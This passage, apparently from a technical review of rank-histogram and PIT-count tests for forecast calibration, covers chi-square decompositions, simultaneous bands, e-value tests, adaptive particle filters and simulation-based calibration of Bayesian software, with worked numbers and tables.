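If the forecasts are right, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of the squares of K independent standard normal variables. The eight bars give only seven degrees of freedom because they must add up to 80, so any seven determine the eighth. Bröcker shows that the proof relies on the counts being independent, which makes the bar heights jointly close to normal and fixes the correlations between them.

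With seven degrees of freedom, X² averages 7 and exceeds 14.1 5 per cent of the time. A value of 8.4 or more occurs 30 per cent of the time (p = 0.30), so the test does not reject uniformity.

But Pearson's test ignores the order of the bars. If they were rearranged as 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 15 and 16, they would slope clearly upwards and X² would still be 8.4. *Testing uniformity*, a page in the guide to the Bayesian modelling software Stan, calls the test simple but "not very highly powered".

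### Testing for a slope or a U

Jolliffe and Primo proposed in 2008 to split X² into parts that correspond to particular shapes. RDocumentation's *SpecsVerification* page gives the calculation for a slope and a U. Each shape has a set of weights that add up to zero, and the two sets are orthogonal, meaning that the products of corresponding weights also add up to zero. For eight bars, the weights are:

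| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| U | 7 | 1 | −3 | −5 | −5 | −3 | 1 | 7 |

We multiply each bar's difference from 10 by its weight and add the products, which gives −8 for the slope and 108 for the U. We then square each sum and divide it by 168, the sum of the squared weights, and by 10, the expected height. The slope part is 0.04 and the U part is 6.94. If the forecasts are right, the two parts are independent and each follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-values are 0.85 for the slope and 0.008 for the U.

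The remaining 1.42 of X² covers all other shapes and has five degrees of freedom. Pearson's test did not detect the U shape because it compared the total X² with the chance variation expected across all seven degrees of freedom.

A directed test is only good at finding the shape it was designed to detect. Suppose that 24 of the 80 counts were 2 and each of the other values occurred eight times, perhaps because of a software error. Pearson's test would give a p-value of 0.002, but the slope and U tests would each give 0.24.

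The forecaster must also choose the shape before seeing the histogram. Applying both tests at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm nearly 10 per cent of the time. Testing the sum of the two parts avoids this. The sum here is 6.98, which has a p-value of 0.03 with two degrees of freedom.

### Too many bars for the data

The chi-square distribution only approximates the distribution of X², and a common rule of thumb is that every bar should have an expected height of at least 5. With ten forecasts and K = 50, the expected height is only 0.2. X² can then take only the values 41, 51.2, 61.4, 71.6 and so on, and a test at the nominal 1 per cent level rejects correct forecasts 1.6 per cent of the time.

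Simulation corrects this error. The tester generates many sets of uniform counts, each the same size as the recorded set, and compares the recorded X² with their X² values instead of with the chi-square distribution. Heinrich simulated a million histograms for each combination of sample size and number of bars.

Another remedy is to merge neighbouring bars. The merged bins can be unequal if each squared difference is divided by that bin's own expected height. Merging the eight bars into four pairs gives counts of 25, 15, 17 and 23, with a p-value of 0.33. Keeping the two end bars and merging the six in between gives 16, 49 and 15, against expected heights of 10, 60 and 10, with a p-value of 0.02. The second merge helped because it kept the end bars, which held the excess, separate from the rest. Heinrich warns that merging generally reduces power, and recommends applying formal tests to the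 original counts and using wider bins only for plots.

He studies how people judge histograms by eye. He left printed histograms in the break room of the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo and asked statisticians to label them as uniform or not. More than 15 took part, and they labelled 432 histograms. He then looked for a simple rule that would reproduce their decisions. The best rule rejected uniformity when X²/N exceeded 0.1, where N is the number of forecasts, and it matched the statisticians' labels four times out of five.

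By this rule, people reject far too many correct forecasts when data are scarce. For the 80 temperature forecasts, X²/N is 0.105, just over the threshold, but a third of correct forecasting records of this size would also exceed it. The table shows how many bars Heinrich's method allows for a given rate of false rejections by eye.

| Forecasts | 5% false rejections | 10% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
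| 50 | 2 bars | 3 bars | 5 bars |
| 100 | 5 bars | 6 bars | 9 bars |

A histogram with two bars can't show that the spread is wrong, so Heinrich advises against using only two, even when the method gives that number. He recommends five or fewer bars for under 100 forecasts and about ten at most for larger records, since he finds it hard to imagine an informative shape that needs more.

### Cumulative plots with simultaneous bands

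A cumulative plot avoids the choice of bins. It shows how many forecasts had a count of 0, how many had a count of 0 or 1, and so on. The running totals for the temperature forecasts are 16, 25, 33, 40, 48, 57 and 65, compared with expected totals of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 70. The totals start above the expected values and end below them, as they do when a histogram of the counts is U-shaped.

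If the counts are uniform and independent, each running total follows a binomial distribution. For example, the number of zeros among 80 counts should lie between 5 and 16 about 95 per cent of the time. With seven totals to check, the chance that at least one falls outside its own 95 per cent limits is well above 5 per cent. But the totals are correlated, especially neighbouring ones, so adjusting the limits as if the totals were independent would make them too wide.

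Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, find limits that hold for all the totals at once. They simulate many sets of uniform counts and record the smallest two-sided binomial p-value in each set. The 5th percentile of these p-values determines the limits at every point. They also give a faster method that needs no simulation. Because the totals are whole numbers, the coverage is not exactly 95 per cent, but they found it was within one percentage point of that for 50 to 2,000 forecasts.

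The smallest p-value for the temperature forecasts is 0.075, at the total of 16. The record therefore lies inside the band, even though the U test rejects uniformity. The band tests for every kind of departure from uniformity, so it is less sensitive to any particular one.

The same plot can help when histograms with different numbers of bars give conflicting results. In an example from Säilynoja and colleagues, a histogram of 250 values stays within the limits for individual bars when it has 20 bars, but exceeds them when it has 50. The cumulative plot of the same values stays inside its band. Säilynoja and colleagues recommend plotting the totals minus their expected values, because the band is otherwise too narrow to see clearly in a large sample.

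The older Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares. It applies the same limit everywhere and is rather insensitive in the tails. Here the largest gap is 6/80, or 0.075, and significance would require about 0.15. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) folds the PIT values around their midpoint before applying this test. Folding the counts the same way combines 0 with 7, 1 with 6 and so on, and raises the largest gap to 0.14. Folding makes a wrong spread easier to see, but it hides a slope because it adds the high and low ends together.

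### E-values and stopping early

All these tests assume that the forecaster fixed the number of forecasts in advance. Testing repeatedly as the counts arrive, and stopping when the result looks bad, makes correct forecasts more likely to fail. Running a directed test on all the counts so far at five equally spaced points, each time at the 5 per cent level, would fail correct forecasts at least once about 14 per cent of the time.

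Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, solve this problem with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative random quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It is like the return on a one-unit bet against the forecasts. If the forecasts are right, no bet has a positive expected profit, so a large return is evidence that they are wrong.

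To place a bet on a count, choose an alternative probability q(n) for each possible count n. When the count arrives, the stake is multiplied by

E = (K + 1) × q(A)

Under a uniform distribution each count has probability 1/(K + 1), so the average of E is the sum of all the q(n), which is 1.

Arnold and colleagues take q from the betabinomial family. A count is betabinomial when the PIT value u follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the count is binomial given u. If a and b are both 1, the count is uniform. If both are below 1, its distribution is U-shaped, if both are above 1, it has a hump, and if they differ, it is asymmetric. The family covers the usual effects of bias and wrong spread with only two parameters.

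For K = 7 and a = b = 1/2, a count of 0 or 7 multiplies the stake by 1.68. The multiplier is 0.90 for a count of 1 or 6, 0.74 for 2 or 5, and 0.68 for 3 or 4. The temperature forecasts have 31, 17, 17 and 15 counts in these four groups, so the final stake is

1.68³¹ × 0.90¹⁷ × 0.74¹⁷ × 0.68¹⁵ ≈ 30

with unrounded multipliers. This rejects the forecasts at the 5 per cent level, which requires a stake of 20. A bet on a hump, with a = b = 2, would have reduced the stake to about two millionths.

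The right shape isn't known in advance, so Arnold and colleagues estimate a and b from the earlier counts before each bet. Their software leaves the stake unchanged for the first 20 counts because early estimates are unstable. Each bet depends only on past counts, so its expected multiplier is still 1 when the forecasts are right. They also tried using the frequencies of past counts as q, which allows any shape but should need much more data when K is 20 or 50.

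The forecaster may stop at any time because a sequence of fair bets stays fair under any stopping rule. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the forecasts are right, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The forecaster can therefore reject the forecasts at the 5 per cent level once the stake reaches 20, even if it later falls.

The guarantee weakens for forecasts made h steps ahead. Counts fewer than h steps apart can then depend on each other, so multiplying all the e-values together is no longer valid. Arnold and colleagues split the counts into h sequences, each taking every hth count, multiply the e-values within each sequence and average the products. To let the forecaster reject as soon as a threshold is reached, they average the highest product reached so far in each sequence and divide by e × ln(h), which is about 3 for three-day forecasts.

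### How often the tests detect a fault

Arnold and colleagues compared the rejection rates of their e-value tests with those of established tests at a significance level of 0.05. They ran 5,000 simulations of 360 forecasts each, with 10, 20 and 50 simulated observations per forecast, and varied both the bias and the spread error. They judged the e-values competitive with tests that fix the sample size in advance, though less powerful when the forecaster doesn't use the option to stop early.

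For the chi-square tests, the rejection rates in this design can be calculated directly if the fault is simple enough. Heinrich used two such faults in his simulations. In one, the density of the PIT value rises in a straight line from 2/3 to 4/3. In the other, it is U-shaped, with a height of 1.5 at the ends and 0.75 in the middle. The approximate rates for 360 independent counts at the 5 per cent level are:

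| K | Slope: Pearson's test | Slope: slope test | U: Pearson's test | U: U test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 92% | 56% | 89% |
| 20 | 49% | 94% | 55% | 95% |
| 50 | 33% | 95% | 43% | 97% |

As K grows, Pearson's test loses power to the chance variation in the extra bars, while the directed tests gain.

A similar calculation shows how much early stopping helps. For the U-shaped fault with K = 10, someone who bets on exactly the right alternative has about a 75 per cent chance of holding a stake of at least 20 after 360 forecasts. If they can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, their chance of reaching it within those 360 forecasts is about 85 per cent, close to the U test's 89 per cent. In practice, a bettor has to learn the shape of the fault first and would do worse.

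### Tests for dependent counts

Ordinary p-values come out too small when forecasts for several days ahead overlap, as in Bröcker's ten-step example. His correction keeps the directed tests but estimates how much the overlap increases their variance. For the U test, it works as follows:

1. Replace each count by its U weight, scaled so that the squared weights average 1 over all possible counts.
2. Add up the scaled weights and divide by √N. The square of the result is the U part of X².
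3. For each gap of 1 to L − 1 steps, where L is the lead time, average the products of scaled weights that far apart.
4. Add 1 to twice the sum of these averages to get the variance, and divide the U part by it.

Suppose the 80 temperature forecasts were for three days ahead and the averages in the third step were 0.4 and 0.1. The variance would be 1 + 2 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 2, so the U part would drop from 6.94 to 3.47 and its p-value would rise from 0.008 to 0.06. The calculation omits gaps of L steps or more, because counts that far apart are independent if the forecasts are correct. With a lead time of one step, the variance is 1 and the ordinary test applies.

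When a test uses several shapes at once, a covariance matrix replaces the single variance. Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, extend the method to separate histograms for different forecasting situations and explain why it is better to test only a few shapes. With 50 simulated observations and three groups, testing all 153 bars would require more than 11,000 covariances. Testing only a slope and a U shape in each group requires only 21. This smaller test has less power against other shapes, but its false alarm rate is closer to the nominal one.

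They also offer a way to group forecasts by the ensemble itself without setting members aside. The forecaster includes the realised value in the grouping rule and treats it exactly like the simulated observations, for example by grouping cases by the average of all K + 1 values. Since the rule doesn't depend on which value is the realised one, the counts remain uniform in each group.

Both methods assume that the statistical properties of the counts stay the same throughout the record. Bröcker and Bouallègue restrict their examples to winter data partly for this reason, and note that long-term climate change could also violate the assumption.

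Dependence can also make tests too lenient. When every observation takes a turn at being predicted from all the others, the cumulative plot varies less than it would for independent values, so the usual band is too wide. Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that remain valid under either kind of dependence, at least approximately at small significance levels. The version for counts computes a two-sided binomial p-value for each running total and combines them through

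T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

If p is uniform, each term follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that one very small p-value can dominate the average. Correlations between the terms therefore have little effect on the chance of a very large T, so the final p-value can be calculated from the Cauchy distribution. A variant they prefer sets the terms with p above 0.5 to zero. For the temperature forecasts, it gives T = 1.04 and a p-value of 0.24. In their experiments with Bayesian models, the new tests had much higher power than tests that assume independence.

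A different kind of dependence arises when all outcomes share the same simulated observations. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (2026) raises this problem for bank risk models, for which the European Central Bank recommends checks based on PIT values. Comparing many outcomes with one fixed sample means comparing two samples, both of which vary by chance. If the two samples are large and equal in size, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that accounts for chance variation in only one of them rejects a correct model nearly a third of the time at the nominal 5 per cent level.

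Other tests check for dependence between PIT values, which is a sign of faulty one-step forecasts. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses the Ljung–Box test, which combines the correlations between PIT values one to four steps apart. It also uses Berkowitz's test, which converts the PIT values to a normal scale and jointly tests whether they have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between successive values. The same tests can be used on counts once they are converted to random numbers on the PIT scale.

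### Statistical significance and the size of an error

A p-value depends on both the size of the error and the number of forecasts. If ten times as many temperature forecasts gave the same proportions, with bars of 160, 90, 80 and so on, X² would be 84 instead of 8.4. The p-value would fall from 0.30 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, although the histogram would have the same shape.

With enough data, even a harmless error becomes statistically significant. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation 5 per cent larger than the forecasts imply, and K is 7. Each end count then occurs roughly 7 per cent more often than it should. Pearson's test at the 5 per cent level would need about 8,000 independent forecasts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, and the U test about 4,600. A weather service that checks hundreds of places every day could collect that many in a few weeks, although forecasts for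 neighbouring places are not independent. In *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, which uses related tests, deviations of about 3 per cent from reliability visibly shifted the p-values towards zero.

X²/N removes most of the effect of sample size, but it overstates unevenness in small samples because it averages K/N even when the forecasts are correct. A better estimate is (X² − K)/(N − 1), which is 0.018 for the 80 temperature forecasts and 0.096 for the 800 with the same proportions. Chance could explain most of the unevenness in the smaller record, but not in the larger one.

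Forecast users may prefer a simpler measure, such as how often the outcome falls outside the range of the simulated observations. With seven simulated observations, this should happen a quarter of the time. It happened in 31 of the 80 temperature forecasts, or 39 per cent, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval from 28 to 49 per cent. With 800 forecasts and the same percentage, the interval would run from 35 to 42 per cent. Whether an excess of that size matters depends on what the forecasts are for, and cannot be determined by a significance test.

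## Simulation experiments with particle filters

A particle filter produces a new forecast at every time step, so its user can test the counts while the filter runs and change the number of particles, M, in response. Choosing M in advance is difficult because the right number depends on the system. Too few particles give a poor approximation, and too many waste computing time. In 2017 Elvira and colleagues proposed using the chi-square test to adjust M. They tried this on simulated systems, where they knew the true state and could measure the error in the filter's estimate.

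### Doubling and halving the number of particles

The algorithm adds a few steps to an ordinary particle filter:

1. At each time step, record the count from K simulated observations.
2. After W time steps, apply Pearson's chi-square test to the last W counts.
3. If the p-value is at or below a low threshold, double M. If it is at or above a high threshold, halve M. Otherwise leave M alone.

The user also sets a minimum and a maximum for M. The extra computation is small as long as K is far below M. A larger W makes the test more reliable but delays the response when the filter goes wrong.

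An older way to adjust M uses the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread over the particles. Very uneven weights suggest that only a few particles contribute much to the estimate. But Elvira and colleagues point out that this measure becomes uninformative once the filter no longer tracks the state. If every particle fits the observation about equally badly, the weights can still be nearly even. The count avoids this problem because the forecasts from such a filter tend to miss the observations.

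### The noisy Lorenz system

The main test case is the Lorenz system, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection. It is chaotic, so paths that start close together soon separate. Elvira and colleagues add random noise and advance time in steps of 0.001:

change in X₁ = 0.001 × 10(X₂ − X₁) + noise
change in X₂ = 0.001 × (28X₁ − X₂ − X₁X₃) + noise
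change in X₃ = 0.001 × (X₁X₂ − 8X₃/3) + noise

The filter receives 2,000 observations, one every 200 steps. Each observation is X₁ plus normal noise with variance 1/2. With K = 7 and W = 20, the algorithm makes 100 decisions in each run. The results are averages over 100 runs, excluding the first half of each.

| Thresholds | Average M | Squared error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (M fixed) | 32,768 | 1.519 | 6,201 |
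| 0.4 and 0.8 | 24,951 | 1.523 | 5,617 |
| 0.35 and 0.7 | 14,840 | 1.524 | 3,014 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 8,729 | 1.529 | 1,532 |
| 0.25 and 0.65 | 2,197 | 3.755 | 131 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 451 | 4.654 | 67 |

The squared error measures how far the filter's estimate of the state is from the true state. Even an exact calculation would leave some error, because the observations are noisy and include only one of the three variables.

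With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, the filter was almost as accurate as with 32,768 particles and took a quarter of the time. Slightly lower thresholds more than doubled the error. Elvira and colleagues present the thresholds as a way to choose between accuracy and speed.

### How the thresholds steer a perfect filter

These thresholds are far above the usual 0.05, so the algorithm often changes M even when the forecasts are exactly right. In that case the p-values are nearly uniform between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, M then doubles in about 40 per cent of blocks and halves in about 20 per cent, so it climbs towards its maximum. With 0.3 and 0.7, M doubles and halves roughly equally often. With 0.2 and 0.6, it halves twice as often as it doubles and drifts down.

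Twenty counts over eight bars give an expected height of only 2.5, and X² can take only the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and so on. No possible p-value lies between 0.34 and 0.40, for example, so low thresholds of 0.35 and 0.4 have the same effect. The exact distribution of 20 uniform counts gives the probabilities that M doubles or halves, which determine its long-run average. If M doubles with probability u and halves with probability d, each value of M is d/u times as common as the value twice as large. The table shows the results of this rule for M between 32 and 32,768 particles.

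| Thresholds | Chance of doubling | Chance of halving | Average M for a perfect filter | Average M reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 36% | 16% | 23,800 | 24,951 |
| 0.35 and 0.7 | 36% | 26% | 14,900 | 14,840 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 30% | 26% | 9,600 | 8,729 |
| 0.25 and 0.65 | 22% | 35% | 620 | 2,197 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 18% | 35% | 215 | 451 |

In the first three rows, the reported averages are close to those of a filter that makes no errors. The average of 8,729 is therefore very weak evidence of how many particles the Lorenz system requires, because it follows from the thresholds and the limits on M. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, doubling the maximum M would roughly double the average, with almost no gain in accuracy.

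The last two rows differ from the others because when M becomes very small, the forecasts deteriorate, the p-values fall, and the algorithm raises M again. The starting value may also contribute, since M takes many blocks to come down from 32,768.

The paper gives the minimum number of particles as 32 in the text but 128 in the table caption. With a minimum of 128, even a perfect filter would average about 670 particles under thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6. A real filter's errors and a high starting value can only raise that average, so the reported 451 suggests that the minimum was 32.

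This explanation does not fit one result, the overall squared error of 1.529 with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. With those thresholds, chance alone should keep M at 256 or below in about a fifth of blocks. Later experiments found squared errors of 2.9 or more for filters with M fixed at those sizes, so the overall error should have been visibly higher.

In a harder version of the experiment, both X₁ and X₂ are observed, but only every 400 steps. The algorithm tests each variable separately. It doubles M if either p-value is low, leaves M unchanged if both are in the middle, and otherwise halves it. This rule favours doubling, because one low p-value triggers it even if the other is high. For a perfect filter with independent p-values and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, M would double in 51 per cent of blocks and halve in 30 per cent, which gives an average M of about 19,300. The reported average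 was 19,652, with a squared error of 2.71. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.65 lowered the average to 7,761 and raised the error to 3.89.

Elvira and colleagues also started the single-variable filter with 10 particles and with 5,000, and M settled at the same level. The starting value therefore has no lasting effect, but this does not show that the level is the right one, because the starting value would also have no lasting effect on a number that doubled and halved at random between fixed limits.

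### Fixed numbers of particles

In their 2021 paper, Elvira and colleagues made the missing comparison by running the single-variable Lorenz example with M fixed at values from 8 to 16,384 and averaging over 200 runs.

| M | Squared error | Mean p-value | Correlation of successive counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 105.63 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 40.19 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 15.69 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 5.90 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
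| 256 | 2.90 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 512 | 1.77 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 1.55 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 16,384 | 1.52 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

A fixed filter with 1,024 particles was thus nearly as accurate as one with 16,384. The adaptive filter with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 used more than eight times as many particles for a similar result. Without running these experiments, a user would not know that 1,024 particles are enough, and the adaptive algorithm did not reveal this either.

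Adapting the number of particles, M, can even increase the squared error. The adaptive filter that averaged 2,197 particles had an error of 3.755, against 1.53 for a fixed filter with 2,048. The one that averaged 451 had an error of 4.654, against 2.90 for a fixed filter with 256. This happens because the error rises so steeply when M is small that time spent with 32 particles adds far more error than time spent with 8,000 removes.

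The table also shows the test's main weakness, which is that it works well only when the filter is failing badly, with a few dozen particles or fewer. Between 128 and 16,384 particles, the error falls by three quarters while the mean p-value moves only from 0.48 to 0.52. A p-value from a single block has a standard deviation of about 0.29, and distinguishing a mean of 0.48 from one of 0.51 with 80 per cent probability would take nearly 900 blocks, or 18,000 observations. An algorithm that acts on one block at a time therefore cannot reliably detect the difference.

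This is probably partly because the squared error depends on the size of a miss, while the count does not. A filter that occasionally loses track of the state can therefore have a large average squared error and still produce fairly even counts.

### Using the correlation between counts

A poor filter produces runs of high or low counts, which make successive counts correlated. In the Lorenz example, this correlation falls from 0.69 with 8 particles to 0.02 with 1,024. *A novel algorithm for adapting the number of particles in particle filtering* (Elvira, Miguez and Djuric, 2016) had already proposed an adaptive filter that tests this correlation instead of the evenness of the counts. The rest of the algorithm is the same, so a low p-value still raises M and a high one lowers it.

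The correlation is informative over a whole record. For 2,000 independent counts, the sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so the 0.11 at M = 64 is about five standard deviations from zero, even though the mean p-value there is an unremarkable 0.43. Over a block of 20 counts, however, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and a correlation of 0.11 cannot be distinguished from chance. Elvira and colleagues warn that this method may require longer blocks, which slow its response.

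They compared the two tests on the growth model, in which the next state is

x/2 + 25x/(1 + x²) + 8 cos(0.4t) + noise

for a current state x, and the observation is the squared state divided by 20, plus noise. They ran it for 5,000 steps with between 2 and 4,096 particles. When the state noise had standard deviation 1 and the observation noise 0.5, the correlation was better at exposing a shortage of particles. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, the chi-square test was better. In both cases, the curve of the correlation against M had much the same shape as the curve of the squared error. This is useful because a user can calculate the correlation from real data but never the error.

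### The number of draws and the length of the block

The growth model also shows that more draws (larger K) make a bad filter easier to detect, though most of the benefit comes from the first few. With blocks of 15 counts and only 4 particles, the mean p-value was 0.036 for K = 2 and 0.0004 for K = 7. With 16 particles it was 0.38 for K = 2, 0.24 for K = 7 and 0.20 for K = 20. With 256 or more particles, the mean was between 0.55 and 0.61 for every K.

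The adaptive version gave a similar picture. Elvira and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.2 and 0.6 and averaged M over the last 50 blocks:

| Block length W | K = 2 | K = 7 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 250 | 270 |
| 200 | 300 | 420 | 440 |

Starting from 16, 128 or 1,024 particles made little difference. With these thresholds, the number of particles, M, does respond to the quality of the filter. M falls until the forecast errors become large enough for the test to detect. The test can detect smaller errors with a block of 200 counts than with a block of 50, so M stops falling sooner with the longer block. If the filter were perfect, the p-values would be nearly uniform for either block length, and this difference would not appear.

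So the number of particles the algorithm chooses depends on W as well as on the system. Using longer blocks improves the filter's accuracy more than increasing K beyond about 5. Neither the block length nor K corresponds to a stated level of accuracy.

The 2017 paper used a version of the growth model with heavier-tailed observation noise, from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The thresholds again traded accuracy for time:

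| Thresholds | Average M | Squared error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 9,739 | 2.87 | 3,613 |
| 0.35 and 0.75 | 7,478 | 3.49 | 2,515 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 6,251 | 4.77 | 1,427 |
| 0.25 and 0.65 | 2,087 | 10.58 | 234 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 232 | 17.70 | 21 |

The text of the paper gives K = 5 and a minimum of 16 particles, but the table caption gives K = 1 and a minimum of 64. K matters because a wrong spread cannot be detected with only one draw.

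The results rule out K = 1. With W = 15 and K = 1, the highest possible p-value is 0.796, from eight counts of one value and seven of the other. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, this is too low for the algorithm ever to halve M, which would climb to the maximum of 16,384 and stay there. With K = 5, a perfect filter would average about 9,700 particles, close to the reported 9,739. The averages do not show which minimum is correct, and the larger errors in the last rows could depend on it.

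### What happens to old errors when M changes

Raising M would be of little use if errors from the period with few particles lingered. Standard proofs leave this possibility open, because they bound the error by the smallest number of particles used so far. The 2021 bound by Elvira and colleagues, whose first term appeared earlier, depends on the current number instead. In the simplest case, its second term, for the inherited error, is

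[2(1 − κ²)ᵂ/(γκ)] × error at the end of the previous block

with the same γ and κ as in the first term. A long enough block makes the factor in square brackets negligible.

"Long enough" can be very long in the theorem. If γ and κ are both 0.1, the factor is 200 × 0.99ᵂ, which is 164 at W = 20 and drops below 1 only when W reaches 528. The theorem shows that old errors fade but gives no useful estimate of how fast.

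The simulations suggest that they fade much faster. Elvira and colleagues ran filters for 1,000 steps, increased M after 500, and measured the error in predicting the observations over the last 250 steps.

| Model | M before and after | Error with the smaller M throughout | Error after the increase | Error with the larger M throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 100, then 1,000 | 0.00890 | 0.00090 | 0.00090 |
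| Linear, normal noise | 1,000, then 10,000 | 0.00090 | 0.000087 | 0.000089 |
| Growth model | 50, then 1,000 | 16.69 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Growth model | 200, then 4,000 | 4.82 | 1.37 | 1.39 |

In each case the enlarged filter was eventually about as accurate as one that had used the larger number of particles from the start. But the measurement began 250 steps after the increase. In the Lorenz example the algorithm could change M every 20 observations, and the experiment doesn't show how much inherited error remains after only 20.

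### A wrong model or too few particles

All these experiments simulate the data from the same model that the filter uses, so uneven counts can come only from the computation. With real data, they may also come from a wrong model.

Earlier work used similar statistics to test the model. In *Assessment of nonlinear dynamic models by Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics*, Djurić and Míguez (2010) generate discrete variables whose distribution is known if the model is correct, and compare them with that distribution. A related conference paper, *Model assessment with Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics*, is about deciding whether to keep or reject a model. The adaptive algorithm instead assumes that the model is correct.

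A second 2017 paper by Elvira, Míguez and Djurić, *Robust inference by particle filtering*, uses the same count and chi-square test to detect a sudden change in the system. When the p-value falls below a threshold, the algorithm refits the model but leaves M unchanged.

In the example, the state equals θ times its previous value plus noise, and the observation equals the state plus further noise. A filter with 1,000 particles estimates θ as it runs. For the first 1,000 steps θ is 0.2, and it then jumps to 0.999. With blocks of 50 counts, the p-value drops sharply below the threshold of 0.01 at the change. The algorithm then discards its estimate of θ and starts estimating it again, while continuing to track the state. The method assumes that M is large enough for the forecast to be accurate whenever the model is.

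Each method gives the wrong response if its assumption fails. If a wrong model produced forecasts with half the right spread, then with K = 7 and W = 20, X² would average about 14.5 instead of 7, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.04. The adaptive algorithm would double M in most blocks until it reached the maximum, without making the counts any more even. Conversely, the Lorenz filter with 8 particles had a mean p-value of 0.04 under a perfect model. A change detector applied to this filter would keep refitting a correct model.

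Correlation between counts isn't enough to distinguish a wrong value of θ from a shortage of particles. If the true θ is 0.999 and the filter uses 0.2, its forecasts are too close to zero, so the counts stay high while the state stays well above zero. Having too few particles can produce similar runs.

A single set of counts is not enough to separate the two causes. One simple approach is to run a second filter on the same observations with several times as many particles, which should reduce errors due to the computation but not those due to the model. The second run takes more computing time, and small improvements may be hard to see for the reasons already given.

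Another approach is to estimate the computational error directly. *Variance estimation in the particle filter* (2015) shows how to estimate the random variation in a filter's results from a single run. If that variation is small and the counts are still uneven, the model is the more likely cause. But using this method to choose the number of particles, M, requires running the filter repeatedly over the whole data set with larger and larger M, so it does not suit a filter that must adapt as observations arrive. *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (2022) develops an estimator that can be used while the filter is running.

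## Using the count to check Bayesian software and to train or correct models

Bayesian statisticians use the count to check their software on data simulated from the model. Other researchers have used it to train generative models or to correct distributions that are too narrow. These uses change what a flat histogram can show.

### Simulation-based calibration

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which gives the plausible values of a parameter before any data arrive, and combines it with data to obtain the posterior. For most models nobody can write the posterior down, so software draws from it or approximates it. Simulation-based calibration, as Talts and colleagues define it, looks for errors in that software:

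1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model, using that value.
3. Run the software on the data set and take K draws from the posterior it produces.
4. Count how many of the draws lie below the value from step 1.
5. Repeat for many simulated data sets and plot the rank histogram.

The true parameter takes the place of the realised value, and the posterior draws take the place of the simulated observations. Steps 1 and 2 produce a parameter and then a data set. Drawing the data first and then the parameter from the exact posterior would give pairs with the same joint distribution. Given the data, the true parameter is therefore a draw from the exact posterior. If the software is right, its draws come from that posterior too, so the count is uniform.

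A single data set can make faulty code look better than correct code, as in this example adapted from Talts and colleagues. Let the parameter θ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the observation y be θ plus independent noise with the same distribution. If θ is 0 and y is 2.1, the correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the true value is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Code that wrongly set both variances to 10 would give the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24, so the true value would be only half a standard deviation away.

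Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed an earlier version of the check in 2006. They took the fraction of posterior draws below the true parameter and converted it to a normal scale before testing it, a step the count does not need. A fraction of exactly 0 or 1 converts to minus or plus infinity, and with 100 draws this happens for about 2 per cent of data sets even if the software is right. When Talts and colleagues applied this version to a regression that Stan handles accurately, the histogram wrongly suggested serious problems.

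In one experiment, Talts and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets and took 100 posterior draws for each. They drew a regression slope from a normal prior with standard deviation 10 but gave the software a prior with standard deviation 1, an easy mistake to make. The histogram was U-shaped because the posterior was too narrow.

This mistake is easier to detect when each simulated set contains less data. If the data alone determine the slope with a standard error of 0.1, the true slopes scatter around the posterior mean 1.4 times as widely as the posterior implies. If the standard error is 0.01, they scatter only half a per cent more widely than it implies, and the check would miss the wrong prior unless it used a huge number of data sets.

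The cumulative plot may show smaller faults that the histogram misses. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation called INLA on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, using 1,000 simulated data sets. Every bar of the histogram stayed within its limits, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low counts. They attribute this to the small number of positive cases, which carry little information.

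One recommendation is to have about 20 counts per histogram bar. By that rule, the 90 test cases in *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026) allow only four or five bars. The study took 2,000 posterior draws for each case, but extra draws don't compensate for having too few cases.

### Thinning correlated draws

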